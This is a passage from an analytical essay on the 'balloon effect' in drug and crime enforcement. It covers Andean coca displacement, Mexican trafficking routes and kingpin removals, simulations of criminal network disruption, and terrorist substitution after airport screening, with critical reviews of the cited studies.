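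Nobody knows how many planes the air forces stopped. At a congressional hearing in 1994, estimates of the number shot down over Peru ranged from 0 to 31. For one operation in 1995, the US military reported 27 planes shot down, but the defence secretary later said that the air forces had intercepted or shot down only 12. The Institute for Defense Analyses, whose price study the National Research Council rejected, estimated that interdictors stopped about 13% of flights from March to November 1995 and deterred another 64%, but nobody had a reliable count of the flights.

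Friesendorf concludes that the campaign was necessary, though not sufficient, for the displacement. "Necessary" seems too strong, since he also accepts that unknown factors may have mattered more. Good evidence supports the weaker claim that displacement would have been slower and smaller without the campaign.

He rejects the balloon metaphor because squeezing a balloon is a single cause, whereas coca moved because of American pressure, a Colombian civil war, a plant disease and a reorganisation of the trade. He does so even though the total area of coca in the Andes stayed near 200,000 hectares between 1992 and 2002, as the metaphor would lead one to expect. The industry also adapted as it moved. Colombian traffickers taught Peruvians to process coca, and Bolivians began to make much more cocaine themselves. Cocaine's share of the coca products that police seized in Bolivia rose from 9%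 in 1994 to 61% in 1995. By the end of the campaign, more countries had people who knew how to turn coca leaves into cocaine.

### The evidence from three countries

Cross-country statistical studies mostly support the balloon effect. Rouse and Arce (2006), in *The Drug-Laden Balloon*, examined how American military aid affected coca growing in the central Andes, controlling for other influences. They found that cracking down on the trade in one area expanded it elsewhere.

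Raffo López, Castro and Díaz España, in *Balloon effects in coca crops in the Andean region (1990-2009)*, also found evidence of balloon effects. They used a separate equation for the area of coca in each country (Colombia, Peru and Bolivia) and estimated all three together. This method, called "seemingly unrelated regressions", allows for shocks that hit several countries in the same year.

Raffo López and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Moreno-Sánchez, Kraybill and Thompson, and read its result as a sign that the total amount of coca hardly changed. The study found that from 1987 to 2001, coca in Colombia rose by about 1% when coca in Peru and Bolivia fell by 1%. But these percentages apply to different areas. In 1990 Peru and Bolivia had about 171,600 hectares between them and Colombia had 40,100. A 1% fall in Peru and Bolivia was then 1,716 hectares, and a 1% rise in Colombia was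 only 401, so less than a quarter of the loss would have reappeared. By 2000 the relative sizes had reversed, and the same percentages would mean that Colombia gained almost three times what its neighbours lost.

The UN totals that Raffo López and colleagues report give a clearer picture of volume.

| Year | Colombia | Peru and Bolivia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 40,100 | 171,600 | 211,700 |
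| 2000 | 163,300 | 58,000 | 221,300 |
| 2010 | 62,000 | 96,000 | 158,000 |

Coca growing shifted between Andean countries in both the 1990s and the 2000s, a pattern known as the balloon effect, but the total area fell only in the second decade. During the 1990s Colombia gained more coca than Peru and Bolivia lost, so displacement was complete. In the 2000s Colombia lost about 101,000 hectares under Plan Colombia, an American-backed campaign against drugs and insurgents. Peru and Bolivia gained only 38,000 hectares, a little over a third of that loss, and the three countries' total fell by 29%.

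The area planted with coca is only a rough guide to the amount of cocaine produced. The UN's estimate of Colombia's coca area in 2000 was a fifth higher than the US government's. Better methods also raised yields between 1998 and 2001, so a smaller area could produce as much of the drug.

A more basic weakness of the regressions is that they contain very little independent evidence. Three countries over 20 years provide 60 observations, but most of the variation comes from one large swing towards Colombia and another away from it. Anything that pushed Peru's crop down and Colombia's up in the same years would look like a balloon effect, and Friesendorf lists several such causes.

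### The evidence from 1,116 municipalities

Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, had far more data. They studied 1,116 Colombian municipalities from 2001 to 2015, using UN satellite surveys of coca and police records of eradication. Their outcome was the change in a municipality's coca area from one year to the next. In simplified form, their "spatial Durbin" model is

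*y*ᵢₜ = *λ* Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼₜ + *βx*ᵢₜ + *θ* Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼₜ + *c*ᵢ + *α*ₜ + error

Here *y* is the change in coca in municipality *i* in year *t*, and *x* is the area of coca the authorities eradicated there the year before. The weights *w* select adjoining municipalities, so the two sums represent what happened in those municipalities. The term *c* covers lasting differences between municipalities, such as climate, and *α* covers anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The full model also includes armed conflict and public spending. If growers simply moved next door, eradication in one municipality would increase coca in the adjoining ones.

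One study found that each hectare of coca sprayed from the air reduced new coca the following year by 0.09 hectares in the same municipality and by 0.07 hectares in neighbouring ones, the opposite of displacement. Pulling up bushes by hand reduced new coca by 0.06 hectares locally and had no effect on neighbours. An earlier version of the study, *Is there a balloon effect?*, covered only 2001 to 2010 and found reductions of 0.08 hectares inside the municipality and 0.03 hectares in neighbouring ones.

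Dávalos and Morales suggest that growers who heard about spraying nearby feared for their own fields. The same mechanism protected the English buses without cameras. This explanation is plausible in Colombia because spraying was the main threat growers faced. In 2009, when about 57,000 families grew coca, the authorities prosecuted only 162 people for it.

The benefit was small, though. The local and neighbouring effects add up to 0.16 hectares per hectare sprayed, so the authorities had to spray about six hectares to prevent one hectare of new coca the next year. In one setting, spraying had the opposite effect. After the government allowed it inside indigenous reserves in 2007, new coca increased in municipalities with reserves and in those around them, by a combined average of 62 hectares.

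Some of the apparent benefit could be a statistical artefact. Police spray where coca has recently surged, and an unusually large increase in one year is often followed by a smaller one the next, with or without spraying. Neighbouring municipalities tend to share the same surge, so their growth would slow too. The model controls for permanent differences between municipalities but not for temporary surges.

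### How both results can be right

Spraying planes may frighten a farmer and his neighbours into no longer growing coca, but the cocaine buyer still wants leaves and can pay farmers in another region or country to grow them. Coca can therefore decline around a sprayed municipality and increase hundreds of kilometres away.

The municipal study would largely miss this kind of displacement. If spraying removed 170 hectares from one municipality and its neighbours, and buyers replaced them evenly across 900 other municipalities, each would gain less than a fifth of a hectare, too little for a satellite survey to detect reliably. If scarcity raised the price of leaf and farmers all over Colombia planted more, the study's model would attribute the increase to national changes that year, not to spraying. Dávalos and Morales's maps are consistent with movement over longer distances. In 2001 the main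 cluster of coca municipalities was in the Amazon region, and by 2015 there were also clusters on the Pacific coast and in the north.

Rincón-Ruiz and Kallis, whose 2013 study Dávalos and Morales discuss, found more coca in municipalities next to those that police had sprayed the year before. But their measure of clustering can't show whether spraying spread the coca or whether police sprayed places in the middle of coca regions. Dávalos and Morales's method is better suited to that question, so their result deserves more weight on whether coca moves between neighbouring municipalities. The country studies are weaker, but they are more relevant to moves between countries.

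### Mexican mayors and smuggling routes

Routes should be easier to move than crops, since a smuggler can change roads without waiting for a harvest. The best test comes from Mexico, where the conservative National Action Party (PAN) led a national campaign against traffickers from late 2006. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, compared municipalities where a PAN candidate for mayor narrowly won with those where one narrowly lost. PAN mayors were more likely to crack down on trafficking. Because chance largely decides such close elections, the two groups of municipalities should otherwise be alike.

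Her main sample had 152 municipalities where the margin in 2007 or 2008 was under five percentage points. To find where traffic went after a crackdown, she built a model of Mexico's road network in which traffickers take the shortest route from the places that produce drugs to the US border or a port. When a PAN mayor took office after a close election, she treated that municipality as closed in the model and recalculated the routes. She then checked whether seizures changed along the predicted new routes.

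Smuggling in Mexico did shift to the predicted routes. When a municipality acquired a predicted route, the chance that police would seize Mexican-made drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4% to 7%. The result was similar when municipalities next to one with a closely won election were excluded, so soldiers operating across a whole district are unlikely to explain it. Cocaine usually enters Mexico at other points and travels by other roads, and seizures of it barely changed. They should have risen too if police had just been searching harder along the new routes.

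Dell also reports that the value of seizures rose by 18%. This figure is less reliable than the rise in frequency because she uses the natural logarithm of the value in dollars and enters zero for months with no seizure. If a typical seizure is worth about $22,000, its logarithm is about 10, so a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the chance of a seizure would alone produce an apparent 16% rise in value. If she had measured value in thousands of dollars, the percentage would be much smaller.

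Dell's study shows that crackdowns divert some traffic, but it can't show what share moved because nobody knows how much each road carried beforehand. Dell thinks it unlikely that the campaign greatly reduced drug supply for long, because traffic was moving to other routes and the government later shifted resources from seizing drugs to dealing with the rising violence. Her route model covers marijuana, heroin and methamphetamine made in Mexico, so it provides little direct evidence about cocaine.

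### Where the harm fell

In Mexico, most of the additional violence occurred where the crackdowns were, whereas the balloon metaphor suggests that pressure relieves one place and moves the problem to others. Municipalities that narrowly elected a PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people than those where the party narrowly lost. Along the diverted routes, the chance of at least one such killing in a month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. Dell roughly estimates that the direct effect on violence was about 30 times the spillover, although her model probably misses some of the places that traffic moved to.

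Over 85% of the drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. Killings increased most, by about 35 per 100,000 people, where a municipality controlled by one trafficking organisation bordered a rival's territory. The increase was 5 to 16 per 100,000 where the neighbours were allies. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the organisation in control and rivals then tried to take its territory.

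Enforcement in one country can also increase violence in another. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020), in *Scarcity without Leviathan*, compared monthly cocaine seizures in Colombia with killings in Mexico, which bought most of its cocaine from Colombia. Violence in Mexico rose in months when Colombian seizures made cocaine scarcer, especially near the US border and in places with several cartels. The paper's abstract attributes 10–14% of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009 to the decline in Colombian supply. The rest had other causes, including the crackdowns that Dell studied.

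One explanation for violence after cuts in cocaine supply is that scarcity makes the remaining cocaine more valuable, and traffickers, who have no courts to settle disputes, fight over it. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, a 10% cut in supply raises the price by about 23% and total revenue by about 11%. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) makes a similar argument with a model in which seizures can raise traffickers' profits, and higher profits lead to more fighting. In this model, the state can reduce violence without increasing supply only by targeting the most violent traffickers.

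The Colombian seizures also challenge the view that enforcement only moves the trade. According to a summary of *Scarcity without Leviathan* from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 to 200 tonnes. In the United States, the price per pure gram rose from about $135 in 2006 to $185 in 2009 for purchases of up to two grams, and from $40 to $68 for purchases of 10 to 50 grams. This three-year rise lasted longer than those that followed earlier interdiction campaigns, which were brief.

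These prices bear on the dispute over how costs pass down the supply chain. The price of larger purchases rose by $28 a gram. Under the additive model, dealers would have passed this on as a fixed sum, raising the retail price by $28 as well. Under the multiplicative model, the retail price would have risen by 70%, or about $95. It actually rose by $50. Other influences on retail prices may have changed in those years, so this is only weak evidence that interdiction raises retail prices by more than the additive model implies.

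But the price rise looks small for a 62% fall in supply. At a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, a 37% higher price would reduce consumption by only about 15%. Cocaine from Peru and Bolivia may have filled part of the gap, demand may have been falling anyway, or the estimate of Colombian supply may be too low.

### A model of the Central American routes

Cocaine on its way to Mexico usually passes through or around Central America. *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) simulates this part of the journey with a computer model called NarcoLogic. The model represents traffickers and interdiction forces as separate decision-makers on a map. The simulated traffickers choose where to send cocaine in response to the interdiction forces, so routes and enforcement change together.

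Magliocca and colleagues' model gave realistic predictions of where and when traffickers moved. The researchers conclude that interdiction has made trafficking as widespread as it is, and that more interdiction will keep spreading it into new areas. A model with a map can show traffickers reaching places they had never used, unlike RAND's simulation, which was limited to eleven existing routes.

A simulation alone cannot support a conclusion this strong, since other causes might produce the same movements. The result also concerns location more than volume. If interdiction spreads the same amount of cocaine over more places, it exposes more communities to traffickers, and the extra harm could be large even though users notice no difference.

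### Cocaine supply and routes since 2010

The cocaine trade has since grown far beyond its size in the 1990s. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its *World Drug Report 2025* that producers made 3,708 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, about a third more than the year before. UN surveys put Colombia's coca at about 253,000 hectares in 2023, four times the 2010 figure. Peru's crop also grew over that period, from around 61,000 hectares to around 93,000, so displacement between the two countries can't explain the increases.

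Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015 because of the health and environmental risks. Coca cultivation increased afterwards, which fits Dávalos and Morales's finding that spraying reduced planting. But cultivation had begun to increase before 2015, and the government's plan to pay growers who gave up coca, part of its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC rebels, may have encouraged some farmers to plant it.

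Ecuador grows little coca but has become a major export route for cocaine. It lies between Colombia and Peru, and its ports send many containers to Europe, often filled with bananas. Its homicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 2018 to more than 40 in 2023 as gangs fought over trafficking and territory. The harm to Ecuadorians is enormous whether or not the total volume of cocaine changed.

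It is unclear how much of this traffic was displaced by enforcement elsewhere, because European demand would have drawn some cocaine even if police had left other routes alone. Friesendorf notes that European prices were already higher than American ones in the early 1990s and that traffickers were redirecting some of their supply. EU countries seized a record 419 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, according to the EU's drugs agency.

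In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, and the next month it extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. Crews faced death rather than arrest, as flight crews had over Peru in 1995. The Peruvian case suggests that crews would demand much higher pay and that traffickers would move cargo to containers, planes or other coasts. But extra pay should matter less at sea than it did over Peru. An extra $1 million for carrying a tonne of cocaine would add $1,000 a kilo, less than 1% of the US retail price in Caulkins and Reuter's figures.

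A fall in the number of suspicious boats would therefore be weak evidence that the strikes had reduced the supply of cocaine. A lasting rise in American cocaine prices would be better evidence.

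## Do criminal networks recover from the arrest of leaders and brokers?

A smuggling route depends on people who know and trust each other, so police often try to break up a network by arresting the few members who connect the rest. In some simulations, losing one member in twenty is enough to break a network into pieces, but real networks often find replacements.

### Hubs and brokers

Researchers draw a criminal network as a set of people joined by links, which may stand for phone calls, meetings or joint crimes. They then measure how central each person is. Degree centrality is the number of direct contacts someone has, and a person with unusually many is a hub. Betweenness centrality measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other people. A person with a high score is usually a broker, who connects people or groups that would otherwise have little or no contact.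 For person *i*,

betweenness(*i*) = Σ σₛₜ(*i*) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between two other people, *s* and *t*, and σₛₜ(*i*) is the number of those that pass through *i*.

In an invented network of seven people, Ana talks to Ben, Carl, Dora and Eva. Carl also talks to Ben and Dora, and Dora talks to Eva. Eva talks to Finn, and Finn talks to Gus.

| Person | Contacts | Betweenness | Effect of an arrest on the others |
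|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | All stay connected |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | All stay connected |
| Carl | 3 | 0.5 | All stay connected |
| Dora | 3 | 1.5 | All stay connected |
| Eva | 3 | 8 | Finn and Gus lose the other four |
| Finn | 2 | 5 | Gus loses everyone |
| Gus | 1 | 0 | All stay connected |

Ana is the hub, but her arrest doesn't split the network because Ben, Carl, Dora and Eva can still reach each other without her. Eva has fewer contacts, but her arrest cuts the network in two because every message between Ana's side and Finn's side goes through her. Betweenness is only a rough guide to whether an arrest will split a network. Ana and Finn both score 5, but only Finn's arrest cuts someone off, because Gus has no other route to the rest of the network.

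### Simulated arrests in the Sicilian Mafia

In *Network Structure and Resilience of Mafia Syndicates*, Agreste, Catanese and colleagues (2015) used ten years of judicial documents to build two networks of a syndicate in northern Sicily. The contact network has 1,716 people, with 8,481 links between those who phoned each other. The co-offending network has 104 people, with 2,596 links between those who took part in the same crime or whom police saw together.

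In simulated arrests, removing fewer than 5% of the people in the contact network, starting with those who had the most contacts, destroyed its largest connected group. But removing 5% of the co-offending network in a single raid shrank its largest group by only 4.76%. That loss was roughly the arrested people themselves, and nearly everyone else stayed connected.

Much of this difference comes from what counts as a link. A phone call links two people, and a few people in the contact network had most of the contacts. A crime committed by ten people creates 45 links, so the average member of the co-offending network was linked to about 50 others, and no single arrest could isolate many people. The 5% figure also overstates how fragile the contact network was, because it amounts to as many as 86 people, almost the size of the whole co-offending network. Most people in the phone data were also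 not known members of the syndicate.

A sparser network can break after far fewer arrests. In *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis* (2020), Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues studied two Mafia clans that infiltrated public works contracts in Sicily. They built one network from meetings between 101 people, who had about five contacts each, and another from phone calls between 100 people. Removing the 5% of people with the highest betweenness reduced the largest connected group by 70%. Choosing targets by betweenness also worked best in Bright, Greenhill and colleagues' *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), which compared five ways of choosing targets with random arrests.

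Police rarely have such a complete picture. Lambiotte (2025) describes data on covert networks as often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable. In the invented network, if Ben secretly knew Gus, arresting Eva would split nothing. The people missing from the records may be the most important ones. Six of the 104 people in Agreste and colleagues' co-offending network never appeared in the phone data. *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (Ficara, Curreri and colleagues, 2022) assigned roles to the people in the two clans and found four bosses in the meetings network but none in the phone network, so an investigator who relied on wiretaps alone would have missed all four.

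Real arrests may also be much less precise than simulated ones. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a group that shared child abuse images on the dark web. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) estimated that police would have had to target about 60% of the group's core users to break the network completely. The actual arrests damaged its connections about as much as removing users at random would have. Each arrest may still have stopped an offender.

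### How an attack can make a network more efficient

In the Mafia simulations, members who are not arrested do not adapt. Cavallaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how the clans rebuilt their contacts after arrests. Agreste and colleagues write that real syndicates adapt to police operations immediately.

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot added recovery to simulations of network disruption. They used Dutch police intelligence on cannabis growing, which needs people in different roles, from finding premises to selling the crop. They simulated the removal of hubs, brokers, people with particular roles or people chosen at random. The network then replaced them from among its remaining members, either at random or with a preference for people close to those who had lost a contact or for people with many contacts.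 They found that a network could even become more efficient after a targeted attack.

Efficiency here is the average, over all pairs of people, of 1 divided by the number of links between them, with zero for pairs that can't reach each other. Before any arrest, the seven-person network has an efficiency of 0.66. Eva's arrest lowers it to 0.43. If Finn then makes contact with Ana, it rises to 0.70, higher than at the start. It would reach 0.68 even if he found Ben, who has few contacts. Which contact Finn finds matters much less than whether anyone on the other side will deal with him.

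The new network is more efficient because messages pass through fewer people, but it does not necessarily grow more cannabis. Efficiency is also an average over pairs of people, and the sum over all pairs falls from 13.8 to 10.5 because the network has lost one person.

The shorter paths also make the survivors easier to catch. Arresting Ana did no harm to the original network, but now that she has replaced Eva, her arrest would cut off Finn and Gus. Duijn and his colleagues similarly argued that police should intervene early, before a network reorganises, and follow up with further rounds of arrests, because each recovery exposes its members further.

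### What a replacement costs

Cavallaro and colleagues explain that criminals usually look for replacements among relatives, friends and people close to those already involved. They need someone with a reliable reputation, so they can't simply hire the best candidate. Mafia rules forbid members to introduce themselves to each other, so a third person has to do it. Arresting that person removes both a contact and the means of vouching for a new one.

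Recruiting a replacement from outside the group's circle widens the choice but is more dangerous, because every approach to a stranger tells one more person about the business, and the stranger may be an informer. A cautious group may therefore prefer a less competent relative. A driver is also much easier to replace than a chemist who can make synthetic drugs. If police arrest both the chemist and the only person who knows another one, the group could be without a chemist for a long time.

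Police may be able to disrupt a network without arresting anyone important. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated an online drug market using records of 16,847 transactions between 7,295 users. Removing the users who held the market together worked well in large attacks. In small attacks, flooding the market with misleading signals or removing many poorly connected users deterred more sales. Online buyers and sellers can't rely on family ties, so confusion may do more damage to their market than to a Mafia family.

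### The Dutch model of 2025

*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents a model in which people decide whether to commit crime and whom to work with. The researchers fitted it to Dutch police intelligence on 295 people and 603 links. They started with 8,995 entries and dropped those involving anyone whose role was unknown, so the model represents a small and well-understood part of what police had recorded.

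Each simulated person has a role, and a criminal organisation needs one person in every role to work. Someone who chooses crime gains *b* for each possible organisation among his contacts and their contacts in which everyone else has also chosen crime. He loses *c* for every possible organisation, working or not, because more contacts make him more visible. The model fits the Dutch data best when *c* is 0.11 times *b*. At that ratio, a person with ten possible organisations loses 1.1*b*, so crime is worthwhile if at least two of them work.

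People also make mistakes. If a change would raise someone's payoff by Δ, the probability that he makes it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/ε))

where ε is the level of error. A change that makes no difference has a 50% chance, and a larger ε brings every choice closer to a coin toss.

In a simulation by van Elteren and colleagues, police isolated some people, gave others new contacts to represent social reintegration, and persuaded others to stop offending. Many networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective strategies and at first reduced both crime and the density of links, but the effect didn't last. In some runs, the share of people committing crime rose while the number of links fell, which made the network harder to see. The researchers call this "criminal opacity amplification".

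The model's assumptions produce part of this effect. People who aren't committing crime neither gain nor lose from their contacts, so they form and drop links at random with even odds and end up linked to about half of everyone else. Criminals in the fitted model keep fewer links. The network therefore tends to become sparser whenever more people turn to crime, regardless of what the police have done.

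The researchers also summarised each run by its largest departure, up or down, from the earlier average. They chose this measure to catch dangerous temporary surges, but a noisy simulation would produce some large fluctuation even after an arrest that had no effect. The repeated return to the old state is more persuasive than the size of the surges, though it too depends on the model's rules for how people reconnect, since nobody observed these 295 people reconnecting.

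*Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a University of Amsterdam news release on the study, recommends ongoing operations that track how a network changes, instead of single large ones. Duijn and his colleagues gave similar advice. Neither model includes new recruits, so the remaining members can only reorganize, and the models may underestimate how well a network recovers over several years.

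### Violence after Mexico removed cartel leaders

From 2006, Mexico's government made the capture of cartel leaders a central part of its campaign against trafficking. Calderón, Robles and colleagues, in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, found that arresting or killing leaders and their lieutenants increased both cartel-related violence and homicides among other civilians. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* lists the four explanations that they proposed:

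- Would-be successors fight each other.
- Rival cartels attack while the group is weak.
- Lower-level members, no longer under control, prey on local people.
- The cartel retaliates against the government.

*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015) compared monthly homicides before and after the capture of leaders. Homicide rates rose substantially and stayed high in the municipality where a leader was captured, and rose by less in other municipalities where the leader's organisation operated.

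The government chose whom to pursue and when, so it might have caught leaders mainly where violence was about to rise anyway. Lindo and Padilla-Romo checked for this in several ways, according to a Cato Institute summary of their study. The increase was concentrated among men of working age, the people most likely to be in the drug trade. Domestic violence and infant mortality didn't change, so a general breakdown of local life is an unlikely cause. These checks can't fully rule out that a cartel war had already begun and made the leader easier to catch.

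Researchers disagree about when removing leaders affects violence and how the effect varies with the leader's rank. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, an article on Mexican trafficking groups, argues that removing leaders should weaken the groups and temporarily reduce violence before they fragment. The Mexico Violence Resource Project reports that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them, and that removing mid-level leaders may reduce violence in the short term. The latter claim conflicts with Calderón and colleagues' result for lieutenants, unless the reduction is too brief for their measure to detect.

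None of this evidence shows how much business the cartels lost. A succession fight shows that the leader mattered, since people would not fight over a position that made no difference, but drugs may keep moving during it.

### Recruitment against arrests and deaths

Leaders are a tiny part of a cartel's workforce. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, tried to estimate how cartels as a whole replace the members they lose. They identified 150 cartels active in 2020, and modelled the size of each one, *C*ᵢ, as

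d*C*ᵢ/d*t* = *ρC*ᵢ − *ηC*ᵢ/*C* − *θ* Σ *C*ᵢ*C*ⱼ*S*ᵢⱼ − *ωC*ᵢ²

The four terms stand for recruitment, arrests, deaths in fights with other cartels, and members who drop out as a cartel becomes too large to manage. *C* is the total membership of all cartels, and *S*ᵢⱼ measures how much cartels *i* and *j* fight.

The model by Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assumes that the state can arrest only a fixed number of cartel members, about 110 a week, so each member's risk of arrest falls as the cartels grow. They estimate that membership rose from 115,000 in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022, which would have lowered the yearly risk from 5% to 3.3%.

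For 2021 they estimate that the cartels recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to fighting and 5,700 to arrest, for a net gain of roughly 7,000.

The model also shows why arrests have trouble keeping up. With only one cartel, there is nobody to fight, and membership is stable when

*ωC*² − *ρC* + *η* = 0

This equation has a solution only if *ρ*² is at least 4*ηω*. To make a cartel of any size collapse, the state has to raise *η* above *ρ*²/(4*ω*). The arrests required rise with the square of the recruitment rate, so a cartel that recruits 10% faster takes 21% more arrests to dismantle.

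Prieto-Curiel and colleagues then projected how the cartels would change by 2027 under different policies. The table compares their results with 2022 and includes a calculation of each policy's effect relative to doing nothing new.

| Policy | Deaths, against 2022 | Deaths, against trend | Members, against 2022 | Members, against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +40% | – | +26% | – |
| Arrests doubled | +8% | −23% | +6% | −16% |
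| Recruitment halved | −25% | −46% | −11% | −29% |

In the model, more arrests lead to fewer homicides than there would otherwise be, although the paper's abstract says they lead to a rise. Deaths rise because the cartels are already growing, and doubling arrests prevents most of that rise. Halving recruitment prevents more deaths, but it is also a larger change. On the 2021 figures, it would keep 9,650 people out of the cartels in the first year, while doubling arrests would remove an extra 5,700. It is also much less clear how a government would halve recruitment, which Prieto-Curiel and colleagues accept would require far-reaching reforms.

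Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, asks why a government shouldn't both reduce recruitment and arrest more cartel members. A rough calculation from the 2021 figures, ignoring dropouts, supports combining them. Doubling arrests would leave the cartels growing by about 1,400 members a year and halving recruitment would shrink them by about 2,500, but doing both would shrink them by more than 8,000. So even if the original paper's model is right, its title is wrong to describe reducing recruitment as the "only way".

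Rojas also doubts that anyone can work out the size of the cartels from this model. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assumed that cartel members made up 10% of Mexico's killed and missing, and 5% of the people sent to prison. They varied these shares somewhat and got totals between 160,000 and 185,000. But data on losses alone can't determine the total, because a loss of about 12,000 members a year could be 7% of 175,000 people or 14% of 87,500. If the smaller total were correct, each member's risk of arrest would be twice as high, and cartels would have to recruit twice as many people relative to their size to avoid shrinking.

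The replacement rule is again an assumption. Each cartel recruits in proportion to its size, regardless of how many members it has just lost. If cartels respond to arrests by offering higher pay and hiring more people, arrests achieve less than the model implies. If arrests frighten off potential recruits, they achieve more.

### The removals since 2024

In July 2024 American agents arrested Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel. In September his followers went to war with the sons of his former partner, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and well over a thousand people died in Sinaloa over the following year. This fits the finding that violence follows the loss of a leader, but it isn't a clean test, because the split in the cartel was partly a cause of the arrest as well as a result of it. One of Guzmán's sons had abducted Zambada and delivered him to the Americans.

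In February 2026 Nemesio Oseguera, known as "El Mencho", died after a raid by the Mexican army. He led the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, which Prieto-Curiel and colleagues rank as Mexico's largest. Gunmen responded by blocking roads and burning vehicles in many states, the kind of retaliation that Calderón and colleagues describe. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether the cartel will hold together or how much of its trade it has lost.

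Mexico's official homicide count fell sharply in 2025, despite the war in Sinaloa. This conflicts with the recruitment model's projection that deaths would rise steadily without a large change in policy. But the model counts missing people as well as known victims, and reported disappearances have increased, so the true fall is probably smaller than the official one. The fall also shows that losing a leader can be disastrous for one state without determining what happens in the rest of the country.

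### When splitting a cartel is the aim

A government may want to break up a cartel even if the pieces fight, because a large organisation can bribe ministers and challenge the army, while a gang of 200 people can usually threaten only a town. By that standard, removing leaders may have partly succeeded in Mexico. The Modern War Institute's *Why Mexico's Kingpin Strategy Failed* reports that the country had more than 200 criminal groups by 2020, partly because of the strategy. It calls this a failure because small groups now fight deadly local feuds over goods such as avocados and fuel, with civilians caught in between.

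This trade-off may change as groups continue to split. In the recruitment model, deaths depend on the number of pairs of people on opposite sides. A single cartel of 10,000 people has no such pairs. If it splits into two hostile halves, there are 25 million, and if it splits into three equal parts, there are about 33 million. If every member fought alone, there would be about 50 million. The first split therefore does half of the possible damage, and later splits add less and less. This agrees with the Mexico Violence Resource Project's report that, beyond some threshold, further fragmentation may not increase violence.

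The calculation assumes that all the parts are equally hostile, which real factions are not. Still, it suggests that the first removal from a large, united cartel is the most dangerous. Lindo and Padilla-Romo's results indicate where killings are most likely to follow, so a government that goes ahead could at least have police ready to protect people there before it makes the arrest.

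## Do terrorists switch methods when one is blocked?

Terrorist groups switch methods when one is blocked, but the evidence on how much they switch is weaker than some economists have claimed. Much of that evidence comes from a single change, the introduction of metal detectors at American airports in January 1973.

The economic theory treats a terrorist group like a business with a fixed budget of money, members and weapons. If one kind of attack becomes harder, because it takes more resources or is more likely to fail, the group achieves more by shifting towards kinds that are now easier by comparison. Two kinds of attack are substitutes if making one harder leads groups to carry out more of the other, and complements if it leads them to carry out fewer of both, for instance because both depend on the same preparations.

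Suppose that terrorist groups have 200 units of resources, that a hijacking and a kidnapping cost one unit each, and that the groups carry out 100 of each. Airport security then doubles the cost of a hijacking. With *H* hijackings and *K* kidnappings, the budget becomes 2*H* + *K* = 200. In a standard economic model, the groups choose the two so that

*K* / *H* = 2^σ

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily they switch.

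| How readily groups switch | Hijackings | Kidnappings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Reluctantly (σ = 0.5) | 59 | 83 | 141 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Readily (σ = 2) | 33 | 133 | 167 |
| Completely | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Kidnappings are complements to hijackings in the reluctant case and substitutes in the last two. The total number of attacks falls unless groups switch completely, because every hijacking they still attempt uses twice the resources. But if a kidnapping had taken only half a unit of resources, each hijacking they gave up would have freed enough for two kidnappings, and the total could have risen. The theory therefore predicts some switching, but not how much or whether the total will fall.

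### Hijackings after January 1973

Compulsory screening looked successful at first. Time's *Eureka Something Works* reported in 1973 that five months had passed without a hijacking of an American domestic airliner. Landes's *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978) showed that the authorities had caught every hijacker between 1973 and 1976. Landes estimated that without compulsory screening and the higher risk of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings in those years in addition to the 11 that occurred.

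That forecast may be too high. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) cites earlier research which found that American hijackers imitated each other. Between 1968 and 1972, each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts on average, and each successful one for ransom led to two. A wave of imitation can fade without police action, but preventing one successful hijacking may also prevent imitations of it.

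Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not tell whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for such switching in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of several kinds of international attack from 1968 to 1988. They evaluated six policies, including metal detectors, the fortification of American embassies and the Reagan administration's "get tough" measures.

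Their method, a vector autoregression, is a set of equations with one for each kind of attack. Each equation predicts this quarter's number from recent numbers of every kind, and variables for the policies switch on when a policy begins. For kidnappings, a simplified version is

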